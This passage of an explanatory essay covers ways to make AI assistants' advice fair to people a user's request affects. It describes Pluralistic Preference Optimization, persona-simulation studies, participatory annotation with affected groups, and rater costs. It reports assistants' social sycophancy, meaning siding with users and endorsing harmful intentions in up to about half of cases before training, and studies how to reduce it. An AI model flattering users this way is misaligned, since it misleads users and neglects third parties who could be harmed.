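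People may also object to a machine making the decision at all. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, showed 254 people a case in which a pedestrian was sacrificed and 269 a case in which the driver was sacrificed. Both groups preferred to leave such decisions to human drivers. A car has no time to consult its passenger, but an assistant can ask the user how much notice the flatmate has had, or offer two drafts. Raters who see only two finished responses can't choose to have the assistant do either.

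Finally, the odds don't account for who created the danger. Guidelines from a German government ethics commission state that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't. Many of Kallioinen's participants disagreed, preferring that the car hit one person on the pavement rather than two on the road. But the guidelines show that fairness can depend on more than the number of people harmed. In the flatmate case, a rater might reasonably want to know whose name is on the lease and whether the flatmate has stopped paying rent, neither of which they can learn from having a one-in-three chance of being the flatmate.

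## Language models that play the affected parties

A developer may have tens of thousands of requests to rate. A person is slow to imagine being the flatmate, the landlord and the user for each one, but a language model can play all three in seconds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this idea in a training method called Pluralistic Preference Optimization. The model identifies the people a request affects, plays each of them, and learns to avoid responses that any of them would reject. The researchers aimed to reduce social sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to take the user's side in personal matters.

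The method can protect the flatmate only if the simulated flatmate objects to the same things as the real one. The team tested how the training affected a model's advice, and other researchers have tested how well models play people.

### From a request to a preferred response

The method starts with two copies of the same language model. One stays frozen and plays the affected parties, while training changes the other. Each request goes through five steps.

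1. The frozen copy lists the people other than the user whom the advice could affect, then keeps the three most relevant.
2. The copy in training writes ten responses. Some answer the request in the ordinary way and some answer from the standpoint of one of the three people. For the rest, the model first rewrites the request from another person's point of view.
3. The frozen copy labels each response as endorsing the user's behaviour or pushing back against it.
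4. The frozen copy plays the three people and the user in turn. Each accepts or vetoes every response.
5. The method pairs responses that all four accept with responses that at least one vetoes, and training makes the accepted ones more likely.

In the paper's example, a busy academic asks whether AI can write their conference reviews. The model named ten affected people and kept the researchers who submitted the papers, the area chair who oversees the reviews, and the academic's partner. It dropped the academic's adviser and parents. The researchers and the area chair might veto a response that tells the academic to put self-care first. The academic and these three parties might all accept one that asks whether the academic owes it to other researchers to read their work.

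The ten responses come from different sources because assistants usually side with the user. If all ten were ordinary answers, they might all do this, and there would be no better response to learn from.

The training step needs no separate reward model. Each response gets a score that depends on how much training has changed its probability:

score = 0.1 × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

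The standard formula for raters' choices then converts the gap between two scores into a predicted preference, and training widens the gap in favour of the accepted response. If the accepted response has become 1,000 times as likely as before and the vetoed one a thousandth as likely, the gap is 0.1 × 13.8 = 1.38 points, and the predicted preference for the accepted response is about 80%. A 200-word response becomes about 1,000 times as likely if each word becomes only 3.5% more likely.

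A second term rewards the model directly for producing accepted responses. The cycle runs three times, with new responses and new votes each time.

### The flatmate's veto

Suppose each party in the flatmate example accepts any response that gives them at least 4 points.

| | User | Flatmate | Landlord | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (blunt) | 10, accepts | 2, vetoes | 7, accepts | Vetoed |
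| Response B (a month's notice) | 6, accepts | 5, accepts | 6, accepts | Accepted by all |

Training would favour B, although A would win a majority vote. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose a veto instead of adding up preferences, partly to stop a majority from overruling one person.

The result depends on the threshold, as it does with the income floor that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups favoured. With a threshold of 2 everyone would accept both messages, and with 6 the flatmate would veto both, so neither threshold would produce a training pair. The groups' rule also selected the highest average among the options that met the floor. The veto doesn't rank the messages that everyone accepts, so a third message that gave the three parties 9, 4 and 9 points would count as no better than B.

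Another difference is that the simulated parties in the published method vote on whether a response endorses the user or pushes back. This suits requests for advice, but both draft messages in this example go along with the user's plan. A simulated flatmate would probably treat them alike, and prefer a reply that asks whether the user has talked to the flatmate first. To choose between the two drafts, a developer would have to change the fourth step so that the parties judge what each message says.

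### What the training changed

The team trained four openly available models and tested each on four sets of 1,000 requests. One set contains statements of harmful intent and another general requests for advice. The other two come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the verdict of the top-rated reply counts as the correct answer. In the other, each conflict is told once by each side, and the model should judge only one narrator to be in the right.

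| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a harmful intention | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Sided with a user whom the crowd judged wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Cleared both narrators of one conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Gap between the model's and people's endorsement rates on advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

These seem to be averages over the four models. For Qwen3-8B, the small Chinese model the team studied most closely, endorsement of harmful intentions fell from 52.3% to 2.8%.

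The endorsement rates cover only responses that openly take a position, and most responses before training didn't take one. The next table converts Qwen3-8B's rates into numbers of responses, out of about 1,000 per row.

| | Openly endorsed | Openly criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intentions, before training | 80 | 73 |
| Harmful intentions, after training | 24 | 831 |
| Advice, before training | 95 | 20 |
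| Advice, after training | 137 | 145 |
| Advice, human responses | 190 | 193 |

On requests for advice, the trained model openly endorsed users more often than before, but it also criticised them seven times as often. Endorsements therefore fell from 83% to about 49% of the responses that either endorsed or criticised the user. Human advisers did both more often than the trained model.

A response can also endorse a plan implicitly, by helping with it without calling it right. Writing the message to the flatmate exactly as requested would usually count as implicit endorsement. Judging from the paper's figures, implicit endorsement fell from about 52% to 5% of responses to harmful intentions, but only from about 85% to 66% of responses to requests for advice. The rate among human advisers was about 52%.

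For the paired conflicts, coin tosses would clear both narrators 25% of the time, so a rate of 26.6% doesn't show that the model identified who was at fault. The team checked for arbitrary answers by asking Qwen3-8B the same questions ten times. Two verdicts on the same account of a conflict agreed 77.5% of the time, compared with about 55% for simulated coin tosses. The trained model's verdicts are therefore fairly stable, though they could still be wrong.

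The model matches human advisers closely partly because the researchers tuned the method on other advice requests until the model endorsed users about as often as people did. Without the term that directly rewards accepted responses, the model endorsed users 80% of the time. With the weight they chose for that term, it endorsed them 57% of the time, and with a higher weight, 33%. They then used the same settings for harmful intentions and the Reddit conflicts, so those results are better evidence that the method works beyond the data used to tune it.

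### How much the simulated parties contributed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the full method with simpler versions to see whether the vetoes mattered. One version only added a sentence to each request asking Qwen3-8B to consider the people whom the user's behaviour might affect. Another kept the training but had the model choose between two responses without playing a role.

| Version | Endorsed harmful intentions | Endorsed users asking for advice |
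|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| Added sentence, no training | 12.7% | 68.1% |
| Trained on the model's own preferences | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| Trained on the parties' vetoes | 2.8% | 48.6% |
| Target | 0% | 49.6% |

Training the model on its own preferences made it side with users slightly more. Its judgments were much more useful when it played other people, so it must have contained knowledge of objections that it didn't otherwise use. This fits Eyal and colleagues' suggestion that perspective-taking can help people use knowledge they already have.

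The added sentence alone accounted for most of the improvement on harmful intentions. The team didn't test the intermediate option of training the model on its answers to a plain question such as "would the flatmate object to this?" The role-play may therefore be unnecessary, as it seemed to be for people.

Two other approaches did worse. When the researchers trained the model to prefer responses that took the same position as a human adviser, it endorsed 89.4% of users asking for advice. Those advisers were outsiders too, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of training on the affected people's own views. A model trained to stay neutral took no position on 96% of harmful intentions, but it often comforted the user and ignored the person who might get hurt. It told one user who had cheated on a girlfriend that the user's feelings were valid.

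In the first round, at least one simulated party vetoed 84.8% of the endorsing responses and 83.7% of the critical ones. The parties were therefore not simply vetoing whatever favoured the user, but they rarely all accepted a response. If a simulated user rejects all criticism and a simulated flatmate rejects all endorsement, every response fails and the request produces no training pair. The method may therefore produce the least training data on conflicts in which people's interests are most opposed.

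With Llama 3.1 8B, an older model from Meta, the simulated parties vetoed everything, and training couldn't begin until the researchers had adapted the method. Under their instructions for adapting it to new models, a developer may remove the user's vote if the simulated user vetoes nearly all criticism. Training can then start, but without the only party whose job is to object to unfair criticism.

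Having a stronger model play the parties made little difference. Qwen3-8B got similar results whether it, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Kimi K3 played them, and somewhat worse results when DeepSeek-V4 did. The team had tuned its prompts for Qwen3-8B, which may have made the other models less effective. Voting with a single label, "endorses" or "pushes back", may also leave little room for better role-play to affect the results.

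### Criticism, computing and the wrong voice

The trained Qwen3-8B more often condemned Reddit users whom the crowd had cleared. It still scored better overall than the alternatives on a measure that accounts for both kinds of error. In the paired conflicts, it condemned both narrators about as often as it cleared both. If someone asks for help after a partner has mistreated them, an assistant that wrongly blames them could do more harm than one that flatters them.

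Further training would probably have increased the criticism. On requests for advice, the endorsement rate fell from 83% after the first round to 70% after the second and 45% after the third, and nothing suggests that the decline would have stopped near the human rate. The method uses no human answers, but a developer needs some to know when to stop training.

The method also takes a lot of computing. If every step takes one call to a model, a single request needs 10 responses, 10 labels and 40 votes, plus a few calls to choose the parties and rewrite the request. That is more than 60 calls per round and about 190 over three rounds. Three rounds on InstructGPT's 33,000 requests would take about six million calls. Developers can use the results for more than one model, because the pairs that Qwen3-8B produced also worked for training Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large.

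As an odd side effect, the model sometimes answered as one of the people in the story, for instance by describing how the user had hurt its feelings. This happened in 26.7% of responses to harmful intentions and 3.4% of responses to requests for advice. Some of the ten responses are written from a party's standpoint, and the model presumably learned to copy the parties' voice along with their judgment. An extra round of training that favoured responses in an assistant's voice cut the rates to 4.9% and 0.6%.

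### The people whom the model plays

All of these tests compare the finished advice with an outside standard: a Reddit verdict, the average human adviser, or the rule that nobody should endorse harm. None compares a simulated party's vetoes with the views of the person it plays. A simulated sister could object for reasons the real sister would find absurd, and the model would still score well if its final verdict matched Reddit's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated parties may reflect stereotypes and that not everyone shares Reddit users' norms.

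Evidence about how faithfully models play people has to come from other tasks. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) covers 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability, with 3,200 human participants. The researchers told four models from 2023 to speak as a member of each group and asked them questions such as what it is like to be a woman in America today. Members of the group answered the same questions, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then checked whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

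They used six measures of similarity on each of the four models, which gave 24 comparisons per group. On the question about life in America, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Like the sighted people in blindfolds, it treated blindness as central to every part of a blind person's life.

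Wang and colleagues trace this to the text that models learn from. Writers seldom state their own race or disability, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind. When the researchers replaced the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a typical name, the answers usually moved closer to those of real group members. A developer could also name the flatmate, since a prompt with "your flatmate Ana, who works nights" may produce answers that rely less on what people say about annoying flatmates.

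The models' answers also varied less than people's. Over 100 answers converted to a five-point scale, the GPT models typically used only three points. A model that plays the flatmate in thousands of requests may have the same problem. If 60% of flatmates would veto a message and 40% would accept it, a model that always plays the typical flatmate will veto it every time.

These results concern open-ended answers from old models. On the tasks closest to rating, such as judging whether a message was toxic, Wang and colleagues found that the models' answers did not tend to resemble those of outsiders, mainly because naming an identity changed the answers very little.

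### Group profiles and real ratings

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested newer models on rating tasks and did find an effect. They used 43,402 ratings that 971 people gave to tweets, Reddit comments and work emails, on five-point scales for intimacy, offensiveness and politeness. They had 23 models, including Qwen3-8B, rate the same texts with and without a profile such as "Black" or "woman". They then compared the spread of each model's predicted ratings with the spread of the matching group's ratings.

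Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. For models trained to follow instructions, as all assistants are, adding a profile that named White people or men moved the ratings slightly closer to that group's, but naming Black people, Asian people or women moved them further away. The shift away was largest for offensiveness, where the profile "Black" moved the models' ratings further from those of Black raters by the equivalent of 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

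The table shows why, using average offensiveness ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Difference between the group and all raters | Change in the models' ratings when given the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated the real differences between Black and White raters, and produced a difference between women and men that the real ratings didn't show. An exaggerated shift adds more error if the model's ratings were already too high. Suppose a model gives a set of comments an average rating of 0.50, while Black raters give them 0.45. If giving the model a Black rater's profile raises its average to 0.58, the error grows from 0.05 to 0.13, even though the shift matches the direction of the real difference between Black and White raters.

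On politeness, the same tendency happened to improve the match with people's ratings. The models rated the emails much less polite than people did, and most profiles raised the models' ratings. This brought them closer even to the ratings of Asian raters, who found the emails slightly less polite than other raters did. A developer who saw only the improved match might conclude that the model understood Asian raters, when the higher ratings had only reduced an error that applied to everyone.

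Bigger models matched people's ratings better overall, but profiles helped them no more than they helped small models. Profiles did help versions of the same models without instruction training, on average for every group. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that the training that turns a model into an assistant causes the problem.

Even a faithful profile would give little information about an individual. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views* cites a 2024 finding by Hu and Collier that personas account for less than 10% of the variation in people's labels.

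The same survey, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), notes that personas still made models' labels more accurate. But even perfect use of a profile that explains 10% of the variation would shrink the typical error by only about 5%, because √0.9 ≈ 0.95. Occhipinti and colleagues cite research, including *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which found that a rater's own past labels are more informative than a profile.

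Models do better at estimating a group's average. Amin and colleagues found that one model's estimate of the share of women who would call a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. That is a modest standard. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, an average of so few labels is typically off by 22 to 28 percentage points.

In a second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, the model's errors were larger for smaller or more specific groups. Step-by-step reasoning also sometimes made a model's estimates worse. The model began applying its own definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would object. A model that reasons at length about whether the flatmate ought to object could make the same mistake.

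"Flatmate" and "area chair" are roles in a particular story, not demographic groups, and the story adds information that a bare profile lacks. Evidence about profiles therefore applies only indirectly to these roles. It still suggests checking whether playing a role changes a model's votes by the right amount, not just whether it changes them.

### How much a role can change an answer

In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) gave a language model descriptions of two business models and asked which was more likely to succeed. They told it to answer from the viewpoint of an investor, the founder or an environmental activist, 20 times each. The probability of choosing the first business model differed by 16 percentage points between investor and founder, 69 between investor and activist, and 85 between founder and activist.

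A role is supposed to change some answers, since an activist and a founder want different things. But this question was about which business would succeed, not which one deserved to. The researchers didn't ask real activists, who might predict success differently from founders, but a gap of 85 points still suggests that the model was answering partly according to what an activist would like. Similarly, if a developer asks a simulated landlord whether a message will lead to an argument, the reply may reflect what the landlord wants to happen.

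Changes that should have made no difference also affected the answers. Rewording the investor question without changing its meaning moved the result by up to 28 points, and adding that Elon Musk or Peter Thiel backed one of the businesses moved it by about 13 points compared with an unknown backer. Six models given the same question chose the first business between 15% and 100% of the time. Camuffo and colleagues used only one pair of descriptions, so the effects may differ in size with other material. A developer can still use their remedy of repeating each judgment with several wordings and several models and reporting how much the answers vary. For the flatmate's veto, this would multiply the 40 votes per request.

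### Models that have read a long interview

A model can play a particular person much better if it is given a long interview with that person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played games for money. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from a long-running national survey. The researchers removed questions that the interviews had effectively already asked.

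| Information about the person | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (the most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on a demographic profile were barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. With only a profile, the model's predictions agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. With both the interview and the survey, they agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the simulation 64% of the time.

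People don't always repeat their own answers, so 79.5% is a fairer standard than 100%. An earlier version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was measured relative to people's own consistency. By the same calculation, the best simulation in the table scores 92% and the demographic profile 76%. Guessing the most common answer scores 75%, so a large part of a high score requires no knowledge of the person.

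The method for protecting third parties uses much less information than a two-hour interview provides. Its only source on the flatmate is what the user wrote, perhaps two sentences from someone who wants the flatmate gone. In the study by Park and colleagues, even a paragraph that people had written about themselves didn't help. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 67.1%, when the researchers deleted 80% of each interview, so about 25 minutes of conversation may be enough for many purposes. But a developer who can talk to the flatmate for 25 minutes can also ask which message the flatmate would prefer. Interviews make more sense for a panel of tenants whose simulations would judge thousands of requests. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games.

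The interviews didn't improve predictions in the games, in which people decided how much money to share with, or entrust to, someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for predictions from a profile, 0.29 for predictions from the interview and survey, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated choices were too close to those that would earn the most money, whatever information about the person the model was given.

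That weakness matters for vetoes, because accepting a compromise often means giving something up for someone else. A simulated landlord might veto a message that a real landlord might accept, losing two weeks' rent to spare a tenant.

### A model behind the veil

Instead of having a model play the separate parties, a developer could give it the veil instruction. A model seems well placed to follow it. *Justice After Identity* points out that a language model represents many social identities without living as any of them, so it has no identity of its own to set aside, as Rawls's choosers do. The essay also asks whether a model simply averages the opinions it has read, or repeats the impartial-sounding language that its developers rewarded.

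A model can be biased even when it has no place in the dispute. Without a profile, the models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested leaned towards White and college-educated raters, and untrained Qwen3-8B leaned towards the user. The veil instruction might reduce the bias towards the user, because it tells the model that the user is only one of the people it could be.

To measure the effect of a veil, researchers would need to know what models choose without one. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) looked at medical decisions in which four principles of bioethics conflict. All 11 models favoured justice over the other principles, choosing it in 57% (Qwen3-14B) to 70% (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B) of the comparisons that included it. When the models chose justice, this most often meant giving everyone an equal share, and less often giving more to those in greater need.

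Equal shares differ from both rules that philosophers associate with the veil. In the invented harvests of 4, 8, 16 and 20 trees, suppose an AI helper can collect eight more. Giving four to each player with a sparse field raises the lowest harvest to 8, while giving two to everyone raises it only to 6. A model that tends to choose equal shares without a veil might also choose them behind one, and a researcher without a comparison group could mistake this for an effect of the veil.

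The paired Reddit conflicts would make a good test. Each dispute exists in two versions, one from each side, and a model that ignores which party it speaks for should reach the same conclusion from both. Researchers could compare the veil instruction with no instruction and with the added sentence about considering other people, which already worked fairly well. They would also need to vary the wording, because a model was probably trained on a lot of text about Rawls, and the phrase "veil of ignorance" might prompt it to repeat his conclusion without evaluating the case. If "you could turn out to be either person" had the same effect, it would be less likely that the model was just repeating Rawls.

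## Asking the affected people themselves

A developer who doubts that raters or models can imagine the flatmate's position could ask people who have had to leave a shared flat. In laboratory experiments, asking a partner worked much better than imagining being that partner. Since 2022, several teams have had members of affected groups judge chatbots' responses or online comments. These people often objected to things that developers' rules and rating forms left out.

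### Complaints that the forms left out

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes eight online discussions that Google DeepMind held with 44 Americans. Women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants met separately, with two discussions per group. Experts on hate speech listed themes that mattered to each group, and a language model used these themes to write sample conversations between a user and a chatbot. The researchers kept borderline samples and left out the plainly offensive ones. Participants rated the samples at home, discussed them for 90 minutes and rated them again.

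The researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules and had experts check the rules against the comments. They then compared these rules with published ones for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows what share of each set dealt with each of several main subjects.

| Subject | Participants | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
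| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Admitting uncertainty and not making assumptions | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

Participants criticized two chatbot responses that a rater looking for insults would have passed. In the first, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship for a doctorate, and the chatbot replied that five years in the software industry meant the user was no longer "underprivileged". One participant worried that this answer could discourage someone for whom cost was a big obstacle. Another thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't judge and sent the user to someone who could. In the second, the chatbot blamed the shortage of African Americans in technology on poor access to computers. A participant called this "partly correct" but said it ignored the worse services that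 states give Black schools.

The comparison has limits. Participants discussed conversations about prejudice, so they had little reason to propose rules on other dangers. They also didn't write the rules themselves or have to agree on them. Finally, counting rules doesn't show how much weight a developer gives each one.

Disabled people raised similar complaints. In *I wouldn’t say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023), 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot in 19 small groups, starting with requests such as a story about a disabled person doing their job. They rarely called the responses toxic or openly offensive, but they objected to stereotypes they knew from films and daily life, such as the disabled person who exists to inspire others and the non-disabled person who comes to the rescue.

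The follow-up survey used three questions from earlier research, on whether a response was toxic, hateful or insulting. The team added a fourth, about stereotypes, after colleagues in a trial chose that label more often than "toxic" or "hateful". Without it, the survey would have had no question about the participants' main complaint. A developer who recruits disabled raters but uses only the three older questions could wrongly conclude that they have no objections.

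Software can rate the same comments very differently from the people they target. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 comments, 175 of them prejudiced against disabled people. Disabled raters gave the prejudiced comments an average toxicity score of 7.07 out of 10, while three widely used toxicity detectors averaged 2.46. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude models from 2024 also gave lower toxicity scores than disabled people did. But on a separate scale for prejudice against disabled people, GPT-4, Claude and Llama gave scores that were too high, especially for harmless comments. Making the models more sensitive would therefore correct the low toxicity scores but make the prejudice scores less accurate.

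The team collected many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people complained about prejudice, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary comments. Another 40 disabled people read the models' explanations and found many of them generic, clinical or judgmental. They wanted explanations that taught readers about disabled people's lives.

Disabled people also use AI models. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) summarises studies in which blind people use models to describe images and autistic workers use them for help with communication. A rater who thinks of disabled people only as the subject of a response may forget that the person asking the question could be disabled.

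### Who counts as an insider

*AUTALIC* (2024) is a collection of 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit, labelled for prejudice against autistic people. Each sentence comes with the sentences around it, because a remark that looks neutral on its own may refer to the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. The nine annotators were trained and familiar with the autistic community, but were not required to be autistic.

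*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) describes a session in which annotators helped redesign the labelling task and simplified its labels. It also reviews research on robots for autistic people. Most of the studies did not involve autistic people in the design, and nearly a fifth did not include their views at any stage. Autistic children tend to prefer robots that don't look human, which designers could have learned by asking, but only 13.9% of the studies used such robots.

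People can take part throughout a project without being the ones affected. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) had 17 activists, 10 researchers and 30 students label comments about six celebrities whom people wanted to "cancel", and asked for their views on the process and possible uses of the data. The celebrities themselves did not take part. Many comments defended J. K. Rowling by attacking the actors Daniel Radcliffe and Emma Watson, who had criticised her, so a rater who considered only Rowling's position could have approved of a comment that abused someone else.

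The labellers' moral outlook, measured with a questionnaire, had no significant relationship with their age or gender, so recruiting equal numbers of men and women would not have ensured a range of moral views. Agreement between labellers, beyond chance, was 0.50 on whether a comment attacked or defended the celebrity, but only 0.22 on whether it was acceptable.

### A conversation about one's own life

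People with relevant experience may not think about it while labelling many posts. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether a short conversation would remind them of it. They had 104 people in Canada and the United States each label ten of 30 artificial posts about immigration, religion or gender. A typical post was "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." The researchers wanted posts that people with direct experience would probably read differently from everyone else.

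Half of the raters had relevant experience, such as having migrated, and half did not. Within each half, some went through these steps before labelling:

1. They described their connection to the topic.
2. They read about a local dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for undocumented migrants.
3. A language model asked them questions about their own lives, for up to five turns.
4. The model turned their answers into a first-person story, which they could reread while labelling.

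The others skipped the last three steps and described their connection to the topic after labelling the posts. Everyone rated harm from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful) and explained each rating.

| Raters | Average harm without the conversation | With the conversation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With relevant experience | 2.88 | 3.16 | +0.28 |
| Without it | 2.68 | 3.08 | +0.40 |
| Everyone | 2.78 | 3.12 | +0.34 |

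The conversation raised harm ratings overall, and the increase was larger among raters without the experience. The difference between the two increases is small, though, and Munir and colleagues report no test of it. Recruiting people for their experience did not significantly change harm ratings, although these people felt the posts were more relevant to their lives. Crude recruitment may be part of the reason. For the posts about gender, it put nearly everyone except heterosexual men into one group, and two of the 12 people recruited as lacking the experience said they had it.

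Agreement fell from 0.11 to 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle many raters and ordered scales. Agreement rose slightly on the immigration posts, which more than half the raters labelled. All these figures are close to chance level, as expected for posts chosen to divide people.

Munir and colleagues think the conversation reminded raters of things they knew but had forgotten. They examined 240 explanations by 24 raters. The share that relied on the rater's own experience, membership of a group or recognition of a familiar kind of rhetoric was 21% without the conversation and 51% with it. Raters recruited as lacking the relevant experience mentioned some part of their background in 10% of explanations without the conversation and 48% with it. This was often a different part from the one the researchers had screened for. Some men judging posts about gender,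 for example, wrote about class or the region where they grew up.

Raters may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who has just talked about belonging and prejudice can guess that the next task is about hidden harm. The researchers acknowledge this, but their main evidence against it is that agreement fell, when they would expect pressure towards one answer to raise it. Such pressure can also lower agreement if only some raters respond to it. Suppose ten raters would all call a post "ambiguous", and a hint moves the five most eager to please to "clearly harmful". The average rating would rise and agreement would fall without any rater having remembered anything.

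The posts about gender are better evidence for the researchers' view. Their average harm rating barely changed, from 2.94 to 2.88, while the ratings became more spread out. Some raters also used their background to argue that a post was less harmful. But 2 of the 12 sampled raters who had the conversation ended all ten explanations with the same sentence, which looks like an attempt to satisfy the researchers. And 5 of the 12 stories the model wrote contained something the person's answers didn't support, so some raters were consulting a partly invented account of themselves. A control group that had an equally long conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cooking, would help to separate the explanations.

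Neither explanation settles whether the new ratings were more accurate. Before the conversation, raters without the experience scored the posts 0.20 points lower than people who had it. Afterwards they scored them 0.20 points higher than experienced raters had without a conversation, so they came no closer to those ratings. Their gap from experienced raters who had also had the conversation shrank from 0.48 to 0.08 points. Which comparison to use depends on whether the conversation improved or distorted the experienced raters' judgments, which is the point in dispute.

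### What reflection asks of raters

Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 online workers to describe how their ethnicity, gender and abilities had affected their lives. The workers then rated the fairness of a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for beauty products, marked the passages that mattered and explained how their identity had shaped their reading. One rater called the job advertisement very fair, then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how often raters would have noticed such things without being asked to reflect.

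The task took 32 minutes on average for two short texts, and some people took over an hour. In interviews, one man said that remembering his childhood efforts to fit in could be "a little bit emotional". A white woman felt guilty about her advantages, and another worried about who would see her personal details.

Some answers were very short, such as "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret these as withdrawal, meaning that people stayed in the study but chose not to put in more thought or emotion. That may be right for some, but one interviewee said she had left out her approval of a passage because it seemed obvious. A developer can't tell from a one-word answer whether the question hurt, bored or puzzled the rater.

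These burdens fall on the people a developer most wants to include. A tenant who has been through an eviction may have to relive it 50 times to rate 50 messages. Gadiraju and colleagues paid participants $450 for about three hours, partly because the chatbot might produce something distressing. A developer could also let raters skip items without losing pay.

### A cost comparison

Suppose a developer wants judgments from three parties on 1,000 requests like the one about the flatmate. The figures below are invented, apart from the number of parties, but they show which costs matter most. Pay is $15 an hour, or 25 cents a minute. Reading a request and its two responses takes two minutes, and judging the responses for one party takes another minute.

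If raters imagine the other positions, one rater reads each request and takes five minutes to answer for all three parties. Each rater costs $5 to recruit and handles 50 requests. If the developer asks people who have been in each position, three people read each request and spend three minutes each. They cost $40 each to recruit and also handle 50 requests each. To ask the actual user, flatmate and landlord, the developer has to find each of them at a cost of $20 and spend ten extra minutes explaining the study.

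| | Imagined by raters | People who have been in each position | The actual parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to recruit | 20 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Recruitment | $100 | $2,400 | $60,000 |
| Paid minutes | 5,000 | 9,000 | 39,000 |
| Pay | $1,250 | $2,250 | $9,750 |
| Total | $1,350 | $4,650 | $69,750 |
| Cost per request | $1.35 | $4.65 | $69.75 |

Recruitment accounts for most of the difference. If each person with the right experience stopped after five requests instead of 50, the developer would need 600 people, and the middle total would rise to $26,250. Adding a fourth party costs $250 if raters imagine that party's position and $1,550 if the developer recruits people who have been in it. A conversation like the one Munir and colleagues used added about 11 minutes per person, which would cost about $160 for 60 people.

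Fair pay also affects the cost. DeepMind paid its participants $75 an hour, which would raise pay in the middle column from $2,250 to $11,250. At the $150 an hour that Gadiraju and colleagues paid, it would be $22,500.

A model would be far cheaper than any of these. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) quotes an estimate that language models cost about a thirtieth as much as online workers. By that estimate, the $1,250 in pay for imagined judgments would fall to about $42, and there would be nobody to recruit. None of these totals includes staff time or the cost of acting on a wrong judgment.

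A large developer can afford the middle option, which would cost about $153,000 for the 33,000 requests behind InstructGPT. A developer can also ask people about rules instead of individual responses, then apply the resulting rules to any number of requests. DeepMind's 44 participants received $6,600 in total, not counting the cost of moderators and experts.

### A correct guess and a say in the decision

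A model that predicted every flatmate's answer correctly would give a developer the same ratings as the flatmates for a fraction of the price, but the flatmates would have had no say. Its predictions would lack authority, because authority depends on who has the right to make the judgment.

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever legitimate to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of Native Canadian women's lives. At a Montreal book fair in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over," saying that such writing disempowered Native authors. Cameron agreed. The complaint was about who got to do the writing, so correcting errors in the books would not have answered it.

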